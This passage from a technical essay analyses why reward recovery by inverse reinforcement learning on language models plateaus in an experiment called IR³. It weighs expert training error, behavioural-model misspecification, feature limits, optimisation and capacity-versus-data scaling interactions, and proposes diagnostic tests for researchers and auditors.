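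The log-ratio identity gives the true reward only if the expert is optimal. The identity already accounts for the penalty on drift from the baseline, so the penalty does no harm by itself, but removing it makes the reward harder to recover. In a sentiment experiment in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a policy with no limit on its KL divergence learned to write phrases such as "worth watching" regardless of the context. From that policy, an observer could infer that stock praise gets the highest reward, but almost nothing about how other responses rank.

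PPO can also penalise the policy for moving away from its own previous version, as in the variant that *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) analyses. Once the policy has stopped changing, this second penalty and its gradient are both zero, so it doesn't move the optimum. But it slows the policy's progress, so a developer with a fixed budget may stop training before the policy reaches the optimum.

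Stopping early can change the order of the recovered rewards as well as their size. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the policy has one adjustable score for each, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a response's score is

π(y|x) × (R(x, y) − average reward)

The average reward here is 0.24. The last column gives the log ratios after one training step, shifted and rescaled so that A is 0 and B is 1.

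| Response | Baseline probability | True reward | Gradient | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0 | −0.187 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.152 | 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.66 |

C is the best response but ranks below B because the policy rarely produces C, so training has barely reinforced it. With unlimited pairs, a reward network of any size would recover the last column. In a real language model, responses share parameters, so the distortion will be less regular, but training still has few chances to reinforce responses the policy rarely produces.

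Training can also progress further on some prompts than on others. Suppose two prompts each have two responses with a true reward gap of 2, and the expert has reached the optimal log ratio on one prompt but only half of it on the other. The recovered gaps are then 2 and 1. Pairwise accuracy is perfect, but the Pearson correlation is 0.95 even after subtracting each prompt's mean.

If the language model can't represent the ideal policy q, even unlimited training won't reach it. At best, training finds the policy π with the smallest KL(π, q) among those the model can represent. This divergence is large when π often produces responses that q rarely would, but it can stay small when π omits some good responses. The expert may therefore drop a kind of response that it can't produce reliably, and an observer would wrongly infer that such responses earn little reward.

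*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes a hypothesis from other research that the true reward may be simpler than its optimal policy. The earlier route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how large this gap can be, since their models learned to recognise correct routes but never generated one. If developers had rewarded such a model for correct routes, its behaviour would have contained no evidence of that reward.

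### How far trained policies are from the ideal

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated where perfect training would have led. If a share α of raters prefers response w to response l, and the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, then the ideal policy satisfies

π*(w)/π*(l) = π_0(w)/π_0(l) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Even an ideal policy can give the better response the lower probability, as in the earlier two-response prompt. Its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability, can therefore be below 100%.

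Chen and colleagues compared four public models with this ideal on a validation set from Alpaca Farm, a collection of preference data. The models' ranking accuracies were between 40% and 42%. The ideal policy's median accuracy over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. Adjusting for response length narrowed the gaps to between 19 and 44 percentage points. Part of the gap may arise because the models learned from other people's preferences. However, Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the baseline ranks wrongly.

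DPO experts may also differ from the optimal policy in a characteristic way. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared trained policies with the optimal one on prompts from IMDb, a collection of film reviews. DPO gave too much probability to responses that are unlikely under the baseline, and captured the optimal policy's most likely responses less sharply. An observer of such an expert would overestimate the reward of unusual responses.

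The experts in IR³ were probably trained with PPO. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) estimated the KL divergence, in both directions, between PPO policies and the exact distributions they were meant to match. The estimates were between 0.87 and 1.32 in two settings, and 14 and 19 in a third.

The log ratio between the actual and ideal policies is the error in the recovered reward, in units of β and apart from the prompt offset. If these errors are normally distributed, each KL divergence above is half their variance.

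1. A KL divergence of 1 implies a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4.
2. Suppose the true rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 3 in the same units, and the errors are unrelated to them.
3. The correlation between true and recovered rewards is then 3/√(9 + 2), or about 0.90.

So an ordinary shortfall in the experts' training would be enough to create a ceiling close to the one in IR³. Whether it did is unknown, because Beigi and colleagues didn't measure how far their experts were from the optimum. If the shortfall did cause the ceiling, the recovered reward would agree better with the actual log ratio between the two models than with the known reward.

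An experimenter can get much closer to the ideal by sampling than by training. Best-of-Poisson draws a Poisson-distributed number of responses from the baseline and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the result is practically equivalent to the ideal exponential form. The calculation first converts each score to its percentile among the baseline's responses, so an observer of this expert would recover percentiles rather than the original scores.

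### The wrong model of the expert

The observer may also have the wrong theory of how the expert chooses actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call this a behavioural model and study which errors in it are harmless. They assume unlimited data and allow any reward, so network size does not affect their results. One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the most total reward the expert can expect to collect after taking that action.

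The table shows which experts an observer can model incorrectly and still be certain of recovering a useful reward. Getting the best policies right is the weaker standard, because two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently.

| Observer's assumption | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is a perfect optimiser | None | None |
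| The expert is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value for the amount of noise |
| The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

A Boltzmann model therefore works for a wide range of experts if the aim is only to find the best policy. Comparing all policies requires the expert's noise to have exactly the assumed form. The amount of noise doesn't matter, because it changes only the reward's scale.

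The observer must also know the driver's discount. Suppose the driver from the earlier example always takes the better road and has a discount of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.8. The motorway is better under either discount, by 9 to 7.6 or by 8 to 7.2, so the true reward fits the driver's choice. Adding 80 to the motorway's first reward and subtracting 100 from its arrival reward leaves its value at 8 under the observer's discount, so the altered reward fits too. Under the driver's actual discount, though, the same change lowers the motorway's value to −1, and the driver would take the other road.

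- With the assumed discount, the change is worth 80 − 0.8 × 100 = 0. The altered reward still predicts the motorway, so it fits equally well.
- With the real discount, the change is worth 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10. The motorway falls from 9 to −1, and a driver with this reward would take the lane.

Assuming 0.89 wouldn't remove the problem, because adding 890 and subtracting 1,000 has the same effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. It uses a form of the STARC distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they are exact opposites. If the assumed discount or dynamics are wrong by any amount, no method based on a standard behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

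These theorems concern the worst reward that fits, which may contain enormous numbers that cancel. Training a network with small weights would probably not produce such a reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards could remove the counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still allowed. For instance, if we knew that only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount would be harmless.

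The results also matter less for language models when the whole response counts as one action. The theorem on discounting doesn't cover this case because it excludes environments in which actions don't affect the next state, and the dynamics of text generation are known. The observer can still be wrong about β, which doesn't affect rankings, or about the exponential form of the expert's policy, which raises the problem of imperfect training again.

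Another of their theorems, which does apply to language models, shows that a small change in the observed policy can correspond to a completely different reward. If an expert chooses between two responses 50.1% to 49.9%, for example, an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference, and the STARC distance treats the reversal as total because it ignores the size of the reward. The danger is greatest when the expert is nearly indifferent, since reversing a strong preference takes a much larger error.

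Human experts are harder to model than trained policies. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that people are often risk-averse and tend to discount the future hyperbolically, whereas most methods assume risk neutrality and exponential discounting. They report that Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

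Learning the behavioural model along with the reward may not solve this. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available if it infers both from one dataset. For example, an expert who perfectly maximises a reward behaves identically to one who perfectly minimises its negative, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

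The observer can assume a bound on the expert's loss instead of perfect optimality, as Kim and colleagues did and Lazzati and Metelli also allow. This weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but it enlarges the feasible reward set.

### Features that lose part of the reward

A reward network can use only the information in its inputs. Suppose two responses to an arithmetic question differ only in one digit, and the network's inputs are features from a pretrained model that describe topic and style but not that digit. The network must give both responses the same score, however many layers it has.

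If the features can't distinguish a group of responses, contrastive training gives them all the same score. The best score for the group is the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over the baseline's responses in it. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 4 and β = 1, this is log((1 + e⁴)/2), or about 3.3, which is well above their average reward of 2. The wrong answer, whose true reward is 0, therefore scores almost as high as the right answer's true reward of 4.

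If a fifth of the reward's variance depends on details that the features omit, no function of those features can have a correlation with the true reward above √0.8, or about 0.894. The pooled example has the same ceiling because a fifth of the variance couldn't be recovered there either, so the height of a ceiling doesn't identify its cause. The pattern of errors is more helpful, because omitted details cause errors mainly in comparisons between responses that differ in those details, including responses to the same prompt.

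Beigi and colleagues don't say whether they also trained the backbone that supplied the reward network's features. If it was frozen, any limit those features placed on fidelity would apply to all four network sizes. The close agreement between backbones is some evidence against this explanation.

Often the information is present but hard to extract, as in the scratching task studied by Tien and colleagues. Enlarging the network may then raise fidelity only slowly, which can look like a plateau if the network's size is doubled just once.

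### The same training schedule for every network

Beigi and colleagues list one learning rate, 0.00001, with batches of 64 and three passes through the data, or about 2,300 updates for 50,000 pairs. If they used these settings for every network, the 210-million-parameter network may have finished training further from its best fit than the smaller ones did. A learning rate that suits one width can also be too high or too low for another.

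Too few updates can look like poor coverage. In the earlier logistic example, only one comparison in a thousand separated correctness from length. Suppose we learn the two weights by gradient descent, starting from zero with a learning rate of 1. The error in the common direction disappears within a few dozen updates. The error in the rare direction shrinks about a thousand times more slowly, so roughly a third of it remains after 2,300 updates. Most optimisers for neural networks adjust the step size for each parameter, so the exact figure would differ, but rare contrasts generally take longer to learn.

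This complicates the experiment on the number of pairs. With three passes through the data, 5,000 pairs provide only about 230 updates, while 100,000 provide about 4,700, so some of the improvement Beigi and colleagues found with more pairs may have come from longer training. But going from 50,000 to 100,000 pairs doubled both the data and the updates and barely helped, so a lack of updates probably wasn't limiting the 98-million-parameter network. The larger network was not trained on the longer schedule.

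### Noise in the sampled contrasts

Sampling noise shrinks with more data, so it isn't usually a common ceiling, but it can be one when recovery is measured by the contrastive loss or by how often the network picks out the expert's response. On the earlier two-response prompt, the expert and the baseline often produce the same response, so even a network that has recovered the true reward perfectly can pick out the expert's only 60% of the time. The pairwise accuracy in IR³ doesn't have this limit, because it compares the recovered reward's order with the known reward's order.

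Noise in the expert response also limits how much extra baseline responses can help. When the expert and baseline are similar, the variance of the estimated reward is proportional to 1 + 1/K for a fixed number of prompts, where K is the number of baseline responses per prompt. The 1 comes from the single expert response, whose noise does not shrink as K grows. Going from K = 1 to K = 4 reduces the variance by 38%, but going from 4 to 16 reduces it by only 15%. The benefit of a larger K would therefore level off early even if sampling noise were still the main source of error.

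## How can a capacity limit be told from a data limit?

Beigi and colleagues enlarged the reward network and the dataset in separate experiments, and fidelity levelled off in both. Some invented numbers show how little that settles. Let the error be one minus the correlation between the recovered and ground-truth rewards, and suppose that

error = 0.05 + max(0.06 × 100M/N, 0.06 × 50K/D)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pairs, and only the scarcer of the two affects the error. With 100 million parameters and 50,000 pairs, both terms are 0.06 and the error is 0.11. Doubling only the network halves the network term but leaves the data term at 0.06, so the error stays at 0.11. Doubling only the pairs also leaves the error at 0.11, because the network term stays at 0.06. Doubling both cuts the error to 0.08.

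A common ceiling of 0.11 would produce the same two disappointing results, but the joint run would also fail. The table compares these cases with an additive law, in which size and data each add a separate error. All the figures are invented.

| Cause of the error | 100M, 50K pairs | 200M, 50K pairs | 100M, 100K pairs | 200M, 100K pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scarcer resource | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
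| A common ceiling | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Separate contributions | 0.11 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.08 |

The additive law comes from research on language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal model, A/N^a is the loss added by a finite network even with perfect training, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite data and training. In the last row of the table, E is 0.05, both exponents are 1, and the other two terms each start at 0.03.

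Under any additive law, the gain from a joint run is the sum of the two separate gains, so two flat lines imply a flat joint run. Anyone who stops after changing one factor at a time has assumed this. A factorial design, which runs every combination of settings, can check the assumption by calculating the interaction:

interaction = error(both doubled) − error(network doubled) − error(pairs doubled) + error(start)

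The interaction is −0.03 in the first row and zero in the other two.

### Do size and data interact in practice?

They do in language modelling. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 combinations of model size and data. An additive law implies that the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, the interaction for very small changes, is zero everywhere. Their estimates were non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so scaling both factors helped more than the separate gains would suggest. They proposed the form

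L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the additive law. As k approaches zero, with the other constants adjusted so that each term declines at the same rate as before, the formula approaches the "scarcer resource" rule in the invented example.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) reports the same interaction in models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The errors of the additive fit rose with data for small models and fell for large ones. When both laws were fitted without the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used to predict its loss, the typical error was 0.0174 for the additive law and 0.0056 for the coupled law, with k estimated at 0.41.

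If we set k = 0.41 in the invented example and keep the same starting and joint errors, doubling either factor alone lowers the error from 0.11 to 0.098. With a realistic interaction, then, the separate lines still slope slightly. But a gain of 0.012 is about as large as the error bars in IR³, which reports correlations to only two decimal places. The published plateaus are therefore consistent with an interaction of this strength. A joint run would show it more clearly, with a gain of 0.03.

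All of this evidence concerns the loss in predicting text, so the value of k for reward recovery could be quite different.

### Running and fitting a grid

IR³ tested four network sizes and five dataset sizes, and the published experiments cover eight of the 20 possible combinations. Other studies have used larger grids, such as *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), which trained 117 models. The closest design with a known reward is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which crossed three reward model sizes with a range of dataset sizes but used preference labels rather than behaviour.

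Videau and colleagues trained small models on every amount of data and models of every size on a small amount of data, which makes an L shape on the grid. The coupled law fitted to these runs predicted much larger runs well, and the design used up to ten times less compute than the full grid. For a study of reward recovery, though, the L shape omits the combination that separates a joint limit from a common ceiling, so it's worth adding at least one run with a large network and many pairs.

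The usual procedure for fitting the additive law is as follows.

1. Measure the error for each combination of N and D, with several seeds.
2. Choose the five constants that minimise the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed errors. The Huber loss squares small discrepancies but grows only linearly for large ones, so a single bad run has limited influence.
3. Repeat the search from many starting values and keep the best fit, because a local search can get stuck. The grid that Hoffmann and colleagues used has 4,500 starting points.
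4. Leave out the largest runs, predict them from the rest, and check whether the remaining errors show a pattern.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, warns that in most searches the constants end up near their starting values. This matters if someone borrows the standard settings for reward recovery, because they start E between 0.37 and 2.7. That range is sensible for text prediction, but the floor in the invented example is 0.05.

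Even a careful search may not determine the constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the additive law to four published collections of training runs, then looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation caused part of the difference, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. They recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits.

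The floor E is the most important constant here because a common ceiling would appear as a high floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an error in the floor distorts the estimated exponents, and that a power law doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. The floor also depends on the chosen formula: from the same runs, Ajroldi and colleagues estimated it at 1.42 with the additive law and 1.03 with the coupled one. A grid is good evidence of an interaction within its own range, but finding the ceiling requires a more direct measurement.

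### How many seeds does a difference of 0.03 need?

Suppose repeated runs of one combination have a standard deviation of s, and there are n runs of each. The standard error is s√(2/n) for the difference between two combinations and 2s/√n for the interaction, which involves four. The three-seed intervals of about ±0.01 in IR³ imply that s is between 0.004 and 0.009, depending on how Beigi and colleagues calculated them. With s = 0.01, to be cautious:

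| Seeds per combination | Standard error of the interaction | Chance of detecting an interaction of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.010 | about 80% |
| 5 | 0.009 | nearly 90% |

Five seeds per combination, or 20 runs for a two-by-two grid, are therefore enough. Detecting an interaction of only 0.01 with 80% probability would take about 32 seeds per combination.

Each repeat should use newly sampled responses as well as new starting weights, or the intervals will leave out the noise in the data. Ideally, some repeats would also use a newly trained expert. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trained every model five times and calculated the loss of the averaged predictions. That is sensible for forecasting, but averaging predictions cancels some of the error that comes from having too little data, so a test for a data limit should average the errors of the separate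 networks instead.

The same paper reports a 2024 finding by Choshen and colleagues that including checkpoints from the middle of training makes scaling fits more accurate. But Ajroldi and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of training helps large models more than small ones, so checkpoints saved before that stage would understate the benefit of size.

### Training the network on the true reward

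The most direct test of capacity is to train the reward network without inverse reinforcement learning. A researcher who knows the true reward can score many responses, train the same network to predict those scores, and measure the correlation between predicted and true scores on new responses. If the 98-million-parameter network reaches 0.99, it can represent the reward, so capacity doesn't explain the 0.89 it reached with inverse reinforcement learning. If the correlation is low but rises with network size, capacity is a limit. If it stays at 0.89 for every size, the likely causes are the input features and the training procedure.

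This test needs many scored responses. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) trained networks to predict known magnetic parameters and found that error tended to fall faster with added data when the network was larger. A direct fit to too few scores could therefore fail to show the advantage of a larger network, as could an experiment with too little behavioural data.

Predicting scores is also an easier task than learning from an expert, so a good result leaves a gap to explain. An intermediate test can narrow it:

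1. Draw K + 1 responses to each prompt from the baseline.
2. Label one of them as the expert's, with probabilities given by a softmax of R/β, where R is the true reward.
3. Train the network on these labels with the usual contrastive loss.

The simulated labels follow the contrastive model exactly, so they don't depend on an imperfectly trained expert. Suppose that, with the same number of prompts, the correlation is 0.99 with true scores, 0.97 with simulated labels and 0.89 with the real expert. Most of the drop in correlation would then come from the expert's behaviour rather than from the network or the contrastive loss. Beigi and colleagues had everything needed for both tests, including five known rewards, but reported neither.

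### Finding the ceiling set by the expert

A researcher with the weights of both language models can skip the reward network and calculate what it was supposed to learn:

1. Add up the log probabilities that the expert gives to the tokens of a response, and subtract the same sum for the baseline.
2. Subtract each prompt's mean from these log ratios and from the true rewards, to remove the prompt offsets.
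3. Correlate the two.

Several recent papers rely on the log-ratio identity behind this test, including *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the log ratio of a model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning as a reward for training another model. *LaSeR* (2025) applies the identity to a reward that a simple program computes by checking the final answer. Tasks with this kind of reward suit the ceiling test because the true reward is known even for a realistic model.

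If the correlation between log ratio and true reward is 0.90, a network that reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly will also score 0.90. A network could score higher by smoothing over quirks in the expert's behaviour, though the pairs contain no information about which differences are quirks.

Also comparing the network with the log ratio distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the invented cases below, the network's errors are unrelated to the true reward once the log ratio is known, so the final column is the product of the other two.

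| | Log ratio and true reward | Network and log ratio | Network and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained expert | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Poorly trained reward network | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

A better reward network would be useless in the first case and would solve most of the problem in the second.

The log ratio uses exact probabilities, while the reward network is trained only on samples. If the researcher sampled with truncation, the expert's weights contain information that the pairs don't. The test still measures the expert fairly in that case, but it overestimates what the network could learn from the pairs.

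A good match with the log ratio can't replace the comparison with the true reward. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, an expert that doesn't fit the assumed model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may differ from the true one.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a checkpoint from halfway through its training. They changed the multiplier in a worked answer about overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2. The log ratio for the altered digit was low, while the log ratios for the surrounding tokens changed little. This result is encouraging, but it is a single hand-picked example, and the model had learned from demonstrations rather than from a known reward.

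Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. But they measure the reward error as the distance from a reward r*, and their proof implies that r* minimises a penalty on rewards regardless of what the expert did. If the penalty is the reward's squared size, r* is zero everywhere. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the log ratio is close to the true reward, and the correlation still has to be measured.

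### Changing the pairs without adding any

To test coverage, a researcher has to keep the number of pairs fixed and change their content. In the earlier logistic example, replacing 500 common pairs with rare ones would keep the total at 50,000 and sharpen the estimate in the rare direction about as much as adding 500 rare pairs did.

For a language model, one could start with 50,000 pairs and replace half of them in one of these ways:

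- **New pairs of the same kind.** This is the control. Any change in fidelity here is sampling noise.
- **New prompts.** These test whether the original prompts covered too few situations.
- **A different baseline.** This needs a second expert, trained from the new baseline on the same reward. It shows how the reward treats responses that the original pair of models never wrote.
- **Separated features.** The researcher selects pairs in which two features that normally go together, such as length and correctness, point in opposite directions.

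All the resulting networks should be tested on the same test set, which must include the situations missing from the original pairs. Otherwise even a successful change will look useless, or harmful, because it leaves fewer pairs for the familiar situations.

The fixed-total experiment by Patel and colleagues comes close to this design, but it measured recovery on the training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts rose together. To separate them, one could hold the total at 30,000 comparisons and use either 100 prompts with 300 comparisons each or 1,000 prompts with 30 each.

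Repeating the test with a larger network is useful because narrow data can hide a capacity limit. If the varied pairs improve reward recovery only in the larger network, both coverage and capacity were limits.

### Training loss and held-out loss

Comparing the loss on the training pairs with the loss on new pairs takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the true reward. If the network does much better on the training pairs, it has learned noise in them, and more pairs of the same kind should help. If the losses are equally high, the network may be too small or badly trained, or it may have learned everything there is to learn.

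The lowest possible loss is often surprisingly high. On the earlier two-response prompt, with one baseline response per expert response, guessing gives a loss of 0.693 and a perfectly recovered reward gives 0.644. Someone who didn't know this would probably conclude from a loss of 0.644 that the network had failed. When the weights are available, scoring responses by their log ratios gives the loss of a perfect network, which is the right standard for comparison.

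| Training loss | Held-out loss | Likely explanation (lowest possible loss 0.644) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.69 | Too few pairs |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | Network too small, poor features or poor training |
| 0.644 | 0.644 | Nothing more to learn from pairs of this kind |

The recovered reward can still be poor in the case described in the last row. If the held-out pairs come from the same two models and similar prompts, they have the same gaps as the training pairs. The researcher should put all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the network can do well on held-out pairs by recognising the prompt.

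### Separating a small network from a badly trained one

A larger network that contains the smaller one as a special case can always match the smaller network's training loss. If it ends with a higher training loss on the same pairs, the problem is in how it was trained. If it ends with the same loss, it is still unclear whether capacity is the limit, and the researcher should tune the learning rate and the number of updates for each size before drawing a conclusion.

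Ajroldi and colleagues found that when the batch size is also tuned, the best learning rate falls roughly as N^(−0.42), where N is the number of parameters. Going from 98 to 210 million parameters would then lower the best rate by about 27%. The other studies they cite imply reductions of 24% to 42%. These figures come from training language models from scratch, so they are a rough guide at best for a reward network. They suggest that a shared learning rate would have been somewhat wrong for the largest network in IR³, though perhaps not wrong enough to hide a large gain. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that large batches and a long warm-up, during which the learning rate rises slowly, made the best achievable loss look worse than it was.

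The training method can matter more than its settings. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in two families of ordinary reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion. RM-R1's own models, which are trained to reason before they judge, improved steadily from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The families also differ in their data and underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it suggests that a plateau under one method may not be a property of the task.

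### When independently trained networks disagree

If the data leave part of the reward open, different networks may fill the gap differently. For any one quantity, such as the reward gap between two responses, the errors of several networks obey an exact rule:

average squared error = squared error of the average + variance between networks

Suppose the true gap is 1. If two networks estimate it at 0.4 and 1.6, their average squared error is 0.36, all of it from disagreement, because the average of their estimates is exactly right. If they instead estimate it at 0.3 and 0.5, their average squared error is nearly the same, 0.37, but almost all of it comes from an error they share, which comparing their estimates with each other would not reveal.

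Disagreement between networks can come from sampling noise or from poor coverage. Retraining the networks on more pairs of the same kind helps tell which, because disagreement from sampling noise shrinks quickly, while disagreement about responses that the pairs hardly cover persists. Each network should have its own sample of pairs, since networks trained on the same sample are affected by the same random errors.

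The networks should differ in more than their random seeds. Beigi and colleagues start the reward network from a pretrained encoder, so two runs with different seeds begin with nearly the same representation of language. Agreement between them would be weak evidence that the data determine the reward.

The backbone comparison in IR³ could have provided a better test at almost no cost. The paper doesn't report how well the three recovered rewards agree with one another. If each has a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the true reward, there are two extreme possibilities:

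| | Correlation between two recovered rewards | Correlation of the three-way average with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Identical errors | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A result near the top row would point to noise or to gaps that each backbone fills differently, while one near the bottom row would suggest a ceiling or bias that the backbones share.

### Scoring well-covered and poorly covered cases separately

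An average over all test pairs can hide chance-level accuracy on a small share of them. Suppose the training data cover 90% of the test pairs well, and the network orders 92% of those correctly but does no better than chance on the remaining 10% of test pairs. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.8%. This matches the published figure for UltraRM, but only by coincidence, since the split is invented. Raising accuracy on the poorly covered pairs to 80% would lift the average by only three points, but it could matter a lot for a policy that training pushes toward such responses.

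The researcher should divide the test pairs by how well the training data covers them before looking at the results. The researcher can estimate coverage by counting the training pairs with a similar difference in features, or by using the probabilities that the two language models give to each response. The poorly covered group needs to be large enough to measure accuracy reliably. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

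Separating the results by type of task can also show that the benefit of extra data depends on model size. When Wang and colleagues did this, they found that extra data helped their largest model on some tests where it didn't help the smaller ones.

### Which tests work on a real model?

An outside auditor usually doesn't know what reward a model was trained on, and so can't use the direct fit, the simulated labels or the correlation between log ratio and true reward. The exception is a model trained on a reward that the auditor can compute, such as a check of the final answer.

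The auditor can still run the remaining tests in some form. They can train a grid of network sizes and dataset sizes using held-out loss in place of the error, compare training and held-out loss, and look for disagreement among the networks. With the weights, or with log probabilities from the developer, they can also check how well the network matches the log ratio. New prompts are easy to try, but a different baseline requires a new expert trained on the hidden reward, which only the developer can supply. None of these tests can detect an error that every network shares and that never affects the loss.

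To help with that last problem, the auditor can first train a new expert from the same baseline on a public reward model and run every test on this expert, where the true reward is known. If the method recovers the public reward poorly, the auditor has little reason to trust it on the hidden one. A good result is less conclusive, because the hidden reward may be harder to recover, as ArmoRM was in IR³.

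The table shows the results to expect if the plateau has a single cause. "Common ceiling" means a limit from the expert's training, the input features or the measure of fidelity. It excludes poor coverage, which has its own column. If only the joint run improves, capacity and sample size are both limits.

| Test | Needs the true reward? | Capacity | Sample size | Coverage | Optimisation | Common ceiling |
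|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | No, if scored by held-out loss | Improves | Flat or worse | Flat or erratic | Flat until retuned | Flat |
| More pairs of the same kind | No, if scored by held-out loss | Nearly flat | Improves | Nearly flat | Flat unless training is also longer | Flat |
| Direct fit to true scores | Yes | Low, rises with size | High | High | Low until retuned | High, unless the features are at fault |
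| Log ratio against true reward | Yes | High | High | High | High | Low if the expert is at fault |
| Same number of pairs, new kinds | To measure recovery | Little change | Little change | Improves where the gaps were | Little change | Little change |
| Training and held-out loss | No | Both too high | Training much lower | Both near the minimum | Both too high until retuned | Both near the minimum, unless the features are at fault |
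| Independent networks | To detect shared errors | Similar errors | Disagree, less with more pairs | Disagree on rare cases, unless they share a bias | Vary between runs | Similar errors |
| Well-covered and poorly covered cases | Yes | Errors on complex cases in both | Errors in both, worse in rare cases | Errors mainly in poorly covered cases | Rare cases worst, better with longer training | Errors in both |
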